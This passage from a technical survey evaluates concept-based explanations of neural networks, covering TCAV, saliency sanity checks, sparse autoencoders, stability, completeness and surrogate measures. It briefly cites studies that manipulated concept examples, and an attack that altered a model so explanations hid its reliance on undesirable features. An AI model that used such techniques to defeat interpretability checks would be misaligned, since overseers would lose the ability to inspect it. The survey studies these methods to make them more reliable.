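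This is good evidence that TCAV can track what a network uses, though the reference, accuracy without captions, is incomplete. It measures whether the picture is enough to recognise a cab, but not whether the caption influences the output. A network could recognise every cab without a caption and still classify one as a cucumber when its caption reads "cucumber". Swapping the captions and measuring the change in the output would have tested that influence directly.

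### Randomising the model

A more drastic test erases everything the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training images but could only guess on new ones.

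Maps from Guided Backprop, a popular method, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Plain gradients, the slopes of the class score with respect to each pixel, changed substantially and so passed. For Integrated Gradients, which multiplies averaged slopes by the pixel values, the result depended on the measure. After several blocks had been randomised, a bird was still recognisable in the map and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance was similar. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

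Adebayo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the multiplication, which puts the bird's shape in the map regardless of the slopes. They also point out that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. Someone who judged the maps by eye could mistake the edge detector's output for an explanation.

A failed test counts against a method only if the two models react differently to the concept. In that case, as in Gat and colleagues' proof, a single explanation can't be right about both. Two classifiers that both ignore colour should get the same explanation for colour, even if one has been trained and the other has random weights.

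Passing means much less. The CEBaB baseline that bases its prediction on a randomly picked review passes even though it uses no information about the food, because randomizing the weights changes the classifier's outputs and therefore the baseline's explanation. Any method that runs the explained model on two texts, including matching and rewriting by a language model, also passes, because its explanations depend on the model by construction.

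Passing therefore shows only that the explanation depends on the model. A stricter version for concept-based methods would measure a concept's effect on the randomised model and require the explanation to match it. A network with random weights might give nearly the same output for every review, and the correct explanation would then be that no concept has much effect.

### Models that rely on a known signal

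Comparing two trained models that differ in one known behavior is more informative. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, after adding a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to all the training images of one class. For the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age, the signal marked children before puberty.

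To check whether each model relied on the signal, they took images that lacked it and that the model did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and counted how often the model switched to that class. A model counted as relying on the signal if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 per cent for every signal and class. Because the effect is measured by intervention, the reference does not depend on any explanation method.

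TCAV's scores for the tag and the stripes differed clearly between defective and normal models, but its scores for the blur did not, even though Adebayo and colleagues tested for blur explicitly. When they looked only at the ordinary medical concepts, as someone unaware of the signal would, they could not distinguish a defective model from a normal one for any of the three signals. TCAV can therefore confirm a suspicion about a visible signal, but it is unlikely to reveal a signal that nobody already suspects.

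The same limits appeared when 200 people used the explanations to decide whether to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who knew about the possible signals, the median rating of a defective model was 2 with TCAV and 4 without any explanation. Among those who didn't know, the median was 3 with TCAV and 4 without any explanation. TCAV was the only method tested that led informed participants to reject the defective model, and no method led uninformed participants to reject it.

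TCAV rarely raised false alarms about the normal models in this experiment, although it did raise one about colour in Goyal and colleagues' bar images. The training data probably explain the difference. Colour matched class in 90 per cent of the bar images, so the network could represent the two in similar directions without using colour to classify the images. The normal X-ray models presumably learned from images in which the tag did not mark any class. A test for false alarms is much harder, and more useful, when the concept is correlated with the class but the model does not use it.

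TCAV gives colour the same perfect score whether 90 or 99 per cent of the bars have their class's usual colour, so it cannot distinguish a network that ignores colour from one that relies on it heavily.

### Sparse autoencoders

Newer work applies the same kind of check to sparse autoencoders, which discover concepts inside language models without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a representation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

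$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Most of the activations *z*ⱼ are zero for any given word. Researchers call each direction *d*ⱼ, together with its activation, a feature. A language model usually describes each feature after reading texts that activate it. Researchers score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict which other texts or words will activate the feature.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In one kind of copy, even the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words) were random. The description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model but were further apart for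 small models.

A control experiment by Heap and colleagues suggests why. When they gave a word a new random embedding every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. In the random copies, each word keeps one embedding, so the network's representations still distinguish one word from another. The published examples from these copies include features that respond to "small", "tasks" or "papers", which are easy to describe. Such descriptions may be correct, but they can't show that the network learned a concept, because the random copies learned nothing.

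The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues calculated each feature's entropy over words,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word or word part *t*. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, and some features responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. In the random models it stayed lower. The failed check therefore counts against the description score as evidence of learned concepts, more than against the autoencoders.

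Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the explanation method instead and left the language model intact. Their main tests used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and a dictionary of 73,728 directions. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions stayed at or near their random starting values, and with versions whose encoder, which determines when each feature is active, kept its random weights.

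The restricted versions roughly match the fully trained ones in the reported headline figures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Probing tests how well single features detect a known concept such as sentiment. An edit transplants feature values from, for example, "Tokyo" to "Paris", and succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French.

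The separate results are less uniform. The table's reconstruction scores come from one type of autoencoder and its other scores from another, with somewhat different numbers of active features.

| | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
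| Editing | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The versions with strictly fixed parts do clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. Fixing the encoder also hurts the descriptions, since only about 30 per cent of its features score above 0.7. The close match in editing comes from the version whose directions only have to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to its start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional representation typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version can therefore learn a great deal, and its good results don't show that random directions are enough.

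The probing result is more damaging, because completely random directions do as well as learned ones on this test. Korznikov and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that, among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test selects the best one.

Their artificial data provide stronger evidence because the correct features are known. They mixed 3,200 features into representations with only 100 dimensions and made some features much more frequent than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered just 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent ones. An autoencoder can depend closely on the data, reconstruct them fairly well, and still miss most of the features that produced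 them.

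## Stability across datasets and samples

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when some part of the procedure varies. An explanation should change only when something relevant does, such as when the model starts to rely on a concept. TCAV, for example, contrasts its concept examples with random photographs, and a new draw of these photographs should not turn an important concept into an unimportant one. A method can be stable when one part of the procedure varies and unstable when another does.

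| What varies | Possible measure | Should the explanation change? |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples used for contrast | Variance of the score or concept vector | No |
| Sample of concept examples | Variance of the score or concept vector | No |
| Concept dataset as a whole | Cosine similarity of the concept vectors | Only if the datasets define the concept differently |
| Random seed | Share of discovered concepts that a second run finds again | No |
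| Layer of the network | Share of layers that agree on the direction of the effect | Not if the explanation is about the whole model |
| Population of inputs | Rank correlation between the concepts' scores | Yes, if the effects differ |

The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its mean over many runs. For a concept vector, one can add up the variances of its entries. Cosine similarity is 1 minus the cosine distance, so it runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of *k* concepts:

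$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of concept *i*. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Swapping two adjacent concepts in a ranking of four gives a correlation of 0.8.

### How many examples are enough

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how TCAV's vectors depend on the number *N* of random examples. Their theorem keeps the concept examples fixed and lets *N* grow:

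$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The theorem assumes that the vector learned from *N* random examples approaches a limit as *N* grows. The variance around this limit is proportional to 1/*N*, so ten times as many random examples should reduce it to a tenth.

They tested this on images, tables, texts and combinations of images and text. They trained 50 vectors for each *N* between 10 and 300 and repeated everything ten times. According to the curves they fitted for one layer of an image classifier, going from 10 to 300 random examples reduces the variance from 0.87 to 0.13 when logistic regression produces the vector. The variance therefore falls to about a seventh of its initial value, while the theorem would suggest a thirtieth, though the theorem only describes large *N*. The result is closer to the theorem for a simpler vector, the difference between the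 average representations of the concept examples and the random ones, whose variance falls from 0.73 to 0.03.

The TCAV score often doesn't benefit in the same way. For a BERT classifier of film reviews, the fitted standard deviation of the score in one layer falls only from 0.24 to 0.15 over the same range, so a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next would not be unusual.

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mostly to the way TCAV counts signs. Suppose 70 per cent of the zebra photographs have a clearly positive sensitivity to a concept, 10 per cent a clearly negative one, and 20 per cent one very close to zero. If the borderline photographs resemble one another, a tiny change in the concept vector can flip all their signs at once, moving the score between 0.9 and 0.7.

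If a sensitivity is close to zero but not exactly zero, the sign of its estimate eventually stabilises, but this can take a very large number of examples. If the sensitivity is 0.01 and sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 1/√*N*, the estimate has the right sign 54 per cent of the time with 100 random examples. Raising this to 98 per cent takes 40,000 examples.

They suggest reducing the variance by averaging the scores of many runs, as Kim and colleagues already did. If one run has variance *σ*², the average of *s* independent runs has variance *σ*²/*s*, so 50 runs would reduce the BERT classifier's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.02. When the supply of random examples is fixed, they recommend many runs with a modest number of examples each.

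Small runs can produce a score that is stable but wrong. Suppose every input has a sensitivity of 0.1, with the same noise as before, so the correct score is 1. Splitting 2,000 random examples into two runs of 1,000 gives an expected score of 0.999. Splitting them into 200 runs of ten gives only 0.62, because the noise often reverses the sign of the estimated sensitivity. Averaging more runs of ten brings the result closer to 0.62 rather than to 1.

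More concept examples also stabilise the vector, but they are harder to find than random ones. Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has only about 50 for the average concept. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

### Two datasets for the same concept

Drawing more examples from one dataset doesn't show what results another dataset would give. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a classifier of 365 kinds of scenes using two parts of the Broden dataset, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). For each of 32 concepts that occur in both, they trained one vector on ADE20k and another on Pascal.

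The vectors detected their concepts well. A random image with the concept scored higher than one without it 92 per cent of the time for ADE20k and 88 per cent for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table). Two random directions in the classifier's 512-dimensional representation typically have a similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" but only 0.006 for "bag".

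Two very different vectors can both detect bags. For example, suppose two entries of the representation are both 1 when an image shows a bag and both 0 when it doesn't. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both detect bags perfectly, although their similarity is zero.

Whether this matters depends on the rest of the network. If the class score is the sum of the two entries, its slope is 1 along either vector and the explanations agree. If the score is the first entry minus the second, the slopes are 1 and −1, so the explanations contradict each other, even though adding a bag has no effect on the score. For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors, not the scores, so their result is a strong reason for concern but doesn't establish how often the scores conflict.

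The paper reports similar differences with other methods. NetDissect labels each neuron with the concept that activates it most. Its labels based on ADE20k and Pascal were very different for 60 of 123 neurons according to the paper's text, or 69 according to its appendix. One neuron was labeled as a pool table detector using ADE20k and as a horse detector using Pascal.

A regression that predicts the classifier's output from the labelled concepts explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and by plaything and road with Pascal. The dataset both defines the concepts and supplies the images whose predictions the regression explains, so some of the disagreement could reflect a real difference between the populations. Pascal's bedrooms, for example, tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Such a difference wouldn't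 justify disagreement between the vectors, because they are supposed to represent the same concept.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a concept dataset that resembles the model's training data. They suggest checking the resemblance by resetting the classifier's last layer and retraining it on the concept dataset to reproduce the classifier's original predictions. In their tests, the retrained layer reproduced 75.7 per cent of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7 per cent with Pascal, so even the full representation, which contains far more than the labelled concepts, did not transfer completely.

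They also question whether the network uses such concepts at all, since many were harder to detect than the scenes they were meant to explain. The median precision score, adjusted for how common each concept or scene is, was 7.6 per cent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. The comparison favours the scenes, though, because the network was fully trained on them, while the concepts were detected with only a linear classifier trained on existing features.

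### The reader as a source of variation

Someone applying this kind of regression to a new image has to decide which concepts the image shows, and people differ in what they notice. Ramaswamy and colleagues had 100 people mark the concepts in photographs and then guess the classifier's prediction from four options.

| Concepts in the explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|
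| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

With 32 concepts, people missed more than 40 per cent of the concepts present, but their guesses were nearly as accurate as with eight concepts (63.6 per cent compared with 64.8 per cent). When told how often explanations of each size matched the model and asked which size they preferred, 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 per cent chose 64.

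Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts. This limit comes mainly from participants' stated preferences, since no participant had to work with more than 32. The recognition rates would support a lower limit.

### What the concept is contrasted with

Researchers also have to choose which distribution to draw the random examples from, and a larger sample can't solve that problem. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, treat the vector as a random quantity and derive its mean and covariance from the distributions of the concept and non-concept examples. They point out that the vector can depend strongly on the non-concept distribution, which is rather arbitrary.

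In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and built vectors for clinical concepts such as irregular streaks, using 70 images for each concept. The vectors distinguished these images from random skin images with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy, where 50 per cent is guessing. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when the contrasting images were ones that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept.

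But the second kind of contrast changed what the vectors meant. The vector for regular vascular structures was more similar to the vector for irregular ones, their opposites, than to any other. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because both vectors used the same contrast images. The pattern disappeared when the contrast images were random.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of TCAV scores is meaningful, because one set of concept vectors barely detected the concepts and the other seemed to represent something else. Many of the scores still looked reassuring. They agreed across layers with either kind of contrast, and irregular structures made a cancer prediction more likely, as a doctor would expect.

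### Disagreement between layers

TCAV measures a concept's influence on a class at a chosen layer, and changing the layer can reverse its sign. In a network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on artificial images of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class when measured at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Linear classifiers could detect the shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy in every layer, so the reversal was not due to a layer failing to encode the concept.

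They prove that a vector in one layer can have an exact counterpart in a later layer only if the network's function between the two is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly along the vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, many set negative values to zero between layers. A step of 1 from a value of 2 then changes the result by 1, but the same step from −2 changes nothing, so no single step in the later layer matches both cases.

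To measure how often layers disagree, they take the share *p* of layers in which a concept's score is above the average score of random vectors, and calculate

$$S = |2p - 1|$$

The result is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 on the artificial images (about 92 per cent of layers on the majority side) and 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes of an ImageNet classifier (about 93 per cent). But 23 per cent of the individual results on the artificial images and 14 per cent of those for the ImageNet classifier were 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers were on the minority side.

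These averages look slightly better than they are, because random results wouldn't average zero. If a coin toss decided the side for each of four layers, the average score would be 0.375.

Nicolson and colleagues speculate that different layers represent different components of a concept, so each score could be correct about its own layer. But when a concept is changed in the input, the whole network processes the change, so the effect doesn't depend on which layer is tested. If the scores from two layers indicate opposite directions, at most one is right about that effect. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, which reveals the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

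### Sparse autoencoders trained twice

For sparse autoencoders, stability also depends on whether a second training run produces the same concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model with the same texts in the same order, varying only the random seed. They used an algorithm to match the features in each pair one-to-one, maximizing average similarity.

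Each feature in an autoencoder has two vectors, one that determines when it is active and one that it contributes to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both vectors matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds, each with 32,768 features, shared 42 per cent of them. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the share was 30 per cent. Among nine Pythia autoencoders trained with different seeds, around 35 per cent of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight.

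Some of the features missing from one of the runs were still interpretable. For example, one run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A description of this feature predicted its activity well, but the matching feature in the other run responded to something else. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. An older type of autoencoder was more stable than the TopK type, which allows a fixed number of active features at a time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way to divide up a representation, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

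Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) soften this conclusion in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimate the probability that a feature similar to a given one reappears in an independent run. The stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the representation and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms in the text.

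They also found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same subspaces, so part of the disagreement is about which directions to use within a shared space. Suppose one run finds three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another finds

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, 1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-2, 1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(1, -2, 2)$$

The second run's features are also orthogonal and span the same space as the first run's. But no feature from the first run has a similarity above 0.67 with any from the second, so with a threshold of 0.7 the two runs share no features. Counting shared features is the right measure for someone who wants to name them individually, but it understates the agreement between runs for someone who only wants to know which part of the representation matters.

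### Stable and wrong

A method that always returns 0.5 is perfectly stable and useless. If a method returns the estimate *Ê* for a true effect *τ*, its average squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{E} - \tau)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{E}] - \tau\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{E})$$

Stability across runs depends only on the variance of a method's estimates. Suppose the true effect is 0.1. A method that always returns 0.5 has zero variance but an average squared error of 0.16. A method whose estimates average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an average squared error of 0.01, so it is much more accurate despite being less stable.

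A stability measure can also improve when the explanation does not. Wenkmann and Garreau found that concept vectors vary less when the regression penalises large coefficients more strongly. Part of this reduction may occur only because the vectors are shorter, since halving a vector's length cuts its variance to a quarter without making its direction any more certain.

Correlated concepts can produce errors that are just as stable. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect striped triangles, using images in which only triangles were red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and "red" got a high TCAV score in several layers, although colour was irrelevant to the class.

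They consider the score misleading because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour. This is not quite conclusive, because every red shape was a triangle, so a network could treat red as additional evidence for a triangle without ever making a mistake. Painting a striped square red and measuring the change in output would show whether the network does this. Repeating TCAV with new random images would not.

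Deliberate manipulation shows even more clearly that a consistent score can be misleading. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) subtly altered the concept examples without changing the model. The altered examples could make stripes seem unimportant for recognising zebras, or corgis seem important for recognising honeycombs, though the strength of the effect depended on the concept, class and layer. Brown and Kvinge repeated each test with 70 sets of random images to make sure that the result didn't depend on which images were drawn. A user who did the same with the altered examples would get a consistent score, so checking where the concept examples come from is a separate task.

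### When an explanation ought to change

Suppose praise of the food raises the probability of a positive rating by 0.4 in short reviews and by 0.1 in long ones. The average effect (CaCE) then depends on the mix of reviews:

| Share of short reviews | Average effect |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16 |

A faithful method reports 0.34 for the first population and 0.16 for the second. A naive stability score penalizes the difference of 0.18. It would rank a method that reports 0.25 both times higher, even though that method is wrong by 0.09 in each case.

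Rank correlation has the same problem. If praise of the service has an effect of 0.25 in all reviews, food matters more than service in the first population and less in the second, so the correct rankings of these two concepts in the two populations have a correlation of −1.

A better test compares the change in the explanation with the change in the reference effect:

$$\Delta = (\hat{E}_1 - \hat{E}_2) - (\tau_1 - \tau_2)$$

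The faithful method scores 0 and the constant one scores −0.18. Computing these scores requires measured effects in both populations, which could also be used to score each explanation directly. Without them, one can still report the effects for short and long reviews separately. Those two numbers should stay the same when only the mix of short and long reviews changes. If they don't, the cause is either noise or another difference between the populations.

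Larger samples help to distinguish real differences from noise. Suppose individual effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 among reviews of similar length. The standard deviation in either population as a whole is then √(0.2² + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3²), or about 0.23. If the observed difference between the averages is 0.18, with 100 reviews from each population, its 95 per cent interval is about 0.12 to 0.24, which excludes zero, so noise is an unlikely explanation. With ten reviews from each, the interval is roughly −0.02 to 0.38, and the difference could be due to chance.

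When no formula for the noise is available, one can estimate the interval with the bootstrap. This involves drawing a new sample of the same size from the existing reviews, allowing repeats, and recalculating the explanation, perhaps 1,000 times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95 per cent of the results.

An interval only includes variation from whatever changed between runs. For TCAV, one should therefore draw new concept examples as well as new random ones in every run, and retrain the vector. In the fitted figures for the BERT classifier, a difference of 0.2 between two populations means little when it comes from one run each, because chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of about 0.22. With averages of 50 runs each, that standard deviation is 0.03, and a difference of 0.2 is far too large to be noise from the random examples.

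Reporting separate explanations for ADE20k and Pascal, each with its own interval, is more informative than averaging their results, which would hide the disagreement between them. Two datasets are also too few for a meaningful interval across datasets. If the two separate intervals are narrow and far apart, more sampling will not reconcile them, and the datasets probably differ in what they count as the concept or in what else their images contain.

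## Whether the model's outputs can be predicted from the explanation

By this criterion, an explanation is good if a person or a surrogate can predict the model's outputs from the concepts alone. A surrogate is a simple model built to reproduce the explained model's outputs. The criterion measures how much of the model's behaviour the concepts account for, and it can be applied to methods that discover their own concepts and return them as unnamed vectors or clusters. Measuring the effect of a concept, by contrast, requires someone to name it and change it in the input, for example by rewriting a review to contain less of it.

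### Completeness

The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, which ConceptSHAP divides among the concepts, uses a surrogate. If the surrogate has accuracy *a*ₛ, the explained model *a*ₘ and random guessing *a*ᵣ, the score is

$$\eta = \frac{a_s - a_r}{a_m - a_r}$$

Suppose a classifier of ten kinds of animals is right 90 per cent of the time, the surrogate is right 75 per cent of the time, and random guessing is right 10 per cent of the time. The completeness is then (0.75 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.81. Without the subtraction, a surrogate that guessed at random would score 0.11 instead of 0.

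The surrogate measures how strongly each concept is present in each part of the input and discards weak values. A small network with 500 hidden units turns these strengths into a full internal representation, and the remaining layers of the original model use that representation to make a prediction. Yeh and colleagues train the small network to make the surrogate as accurate as possible. For a film-review classifier with 90 per cent accuracy, they report a completeness of 0.97 with four concepts. Guessing between two classes gives 50 per cent accuracy, so the surrogate must have been right about 89 per cent of the time.

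Completeness is a property of a whole set of concepts. In an example by Yeh and colleagues, a model's output depends on whether the number of concepts present in the input is odd or even. A surrogate given all the concepts but one predicts the output no better than chance, so the completeness is 0, and it rises to 1 when the last concept is added. A method that scores the concepts one at a time by their slopes could miss all of them.

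One weakness of the completeness score is that it measures the accuracy of both the model and the surrogate against the correct labels. If each is right 90 per cent of the time but they make their mistakes on different inputs, they agree on only 80 per cent of inputs, yet the completeness is 1. The score can exceed 1 if the surrogate is right more often than the model. Counting how often the two agree would fix this.

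### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes concepts from the input or the network, starting with the one the explanation ranks as most important, and measures how quickly the output deteriorates. An insertion test starts with all the concepts removed and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is correct, the output should deteriorate quickly during deletion and recover quickly during insertion.

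In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) list six different deletion tests for five concept discovery methods. One paints the relevant pixels grey, another fills them in with plausible content, and others set a concept's activation or the associated weights to zero. They argue that none of these tests is reliable, for two reasons. Setting activations or weights to zero may not remove the concept completely, or may damage other concepts. The altered input or representation may also be unlike anything the network has encountered, and the network can then behave erratically.

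For example, suppose the activation for a restaurant's noise level is between 4 and 6 for every real review, and the rating is the same throughout this range but drops sharply when the activation falls below 2. Setting the activation to zero therefore makes noise look like a decisive concept, although noise never affects the rating of a real review. Kumar and Ahuja also cite an attack by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, who changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that explanations no longer showed that it relied on undesirable features.

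Retraining the classifier after each removal gets it used to the altered inputs, but the results then apply to a different classifier. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) mentions another problem, which is that a deletion test favours explanation methods that internally use the same replacement value as the test.

Redundant concepts make the deletion and insertion tests disagree, even when the removal is clean. In the earlier example where praise of either the food or the service earns five stars, the deletion test ranks food as unimportant, but the insertion test ranks it as decisive because praise of the food alone restores all five stars.

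These objections apply to crude interventions, but not to a crowdworker's rewrite of a sentence about the lobster. Kumar and Ahuja draw a different conclusion. They avoid interventions and prefer to improve the surrogate.

### Complex surrogates and a linear one

Kumar and Ahuja criticize complex surrogates because the surrogates' contribution to the predictions is credited to the concepts. The surrogate in the completeness score has about a million learned parameters when applied to the image classifier in their experiments. A person given five concepts and their importance scores can't do the same calculation, so a high completeness score doesn't mean that a person could predict the output from the explanation. The surrogate used to evaluate ICE, another discovery method, has no learned parameters, but it also rebuilds the model's representation before making a prediction. Neither surrogate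 uses the importance scores, so these could be completely wrong without affecting the result. Both measures also cover only one class per input and don't count errors about the others.

Their own measure, SURF, multiplies the strength of each concept by its importance and adds up the products:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, s_{i,k}(x)$$

Here *s* is how strongly concept *k* of class *i* is present in input *x*, *α* is the concept's importance, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the predicted score for the class. The surrogate is not trained. It multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and adds the results. If an image has "stripes" with strength 2 and importance 1.5, and "grass" with strength 1 and importance 0.5, the predicted score for "zebra" is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5.

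SURF reports two errors, the first of which is the average absolute difference between the surrogate's class scores and the model's. The second converts the scores into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. If the model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate's are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the second error is 0.2, because the surrogate puts a fifth of the probability on the wrong class. The first error treats all classes equally, while the second gives more weight to the likely ones.

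To compare the measures, Kumar and Ahuja constructed explanations whose relative quality is known. The last layer of an image classifier is a weighted sum, so its weights, written as concepts and importances, are a perfect explanation of that layer. They then replaced first the importances and then the concepts as well with random numbers. The classifier was a ResNet-50 for Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of objects. Each cell in the table gives the error in the probabilities, then how often the surrogate and the model chose the same class.

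| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness surrogate | 0.865, 9% | 0.865, 9% | 0.125, 98% |
| ICE surrogate | 0, 100% | 0, 100% | 0.882, 3% |
| SURF | 0, 100% | 0.862, 98% | 0.883, 1% |

Only SURF gets worse at each step. The completeness surrogate does far better with random concepts than with perfect ones. This supports the complaint, because a large enough surrogate can extract the answer from almost any set of directions. The surrogate probably fails with the perfect explanation because of a training problem, since the concept strengths are then nearly the model's own class scores, which a network with 500 hidden units should be able to reproduce. The ICE surrogate fails the check only when the importances are random, and it was never meant to evaluate them.

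In SURF's middle column, where the importances were random, the surrogate still chose the right class 98 per cent of the time, but its error in the probabilities was almost as large as when everything was random. Its scores for the correct class were off by 83 per cent on average, so they were probably in a reasonable order but much too small. Small scores produce nearly equal probabilities for all classes. SURF therefore penalises an explanation with the wrong scale about as heavily as one with no information.

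### The ranking of discovery methods

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. The bottom row repeats the result for random explanations.

| Method | What its concepts are | Error in scores | Error in probabilities | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Directions from a learned dictionary | **1.04** | **0.195** | 99.2% |
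| HU-MCD | Subspaces, found with an image segmentation model | 1.97 | 0.384 | **99.7%** |
| MCD | Subspaces of several dimensions | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| CRAFT | Non-negative parts, split repeatedly | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Vectors that maximise completeness | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| ICE | Non-negative parts | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CDISCO | Directions from a matrix decomposition | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
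| Random explanation | Random directions | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Four of the seven have a larger error in the scores than the random explanation does. But for two of those four, ICE and CRAFT, the predicted class matches the model's at least nine times out of ten, so someone who only wants to know which class the model will choose can use these explanations. Allowing SURF to multiply all its scores by a single fitted number would distinguish explanations that only have the wrong scale from uninformative ones.

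The ranking of the methods changes with the task. When a network had to detect attributes of faces, MCD did better than the sparse autoencoder, with an error in the scores of 2.83 against 3.16 and an accuracy of 97 per cent against 82. CRAFT's accuracy on these yes-or-no questions was only 20 per cent. Since CRAFT's concepts are non-negative, its predicted scores may never fall below zero, which would mean answering "present" for every attribute. If so, always answering "absent" would be right 80 per cent of the time, only two points below the sparse autoencoder's accuracy. On a third task, estimating a person's age, the sparse autoencoder's average error was 3.7 years, while CDISCO's was 32.6.

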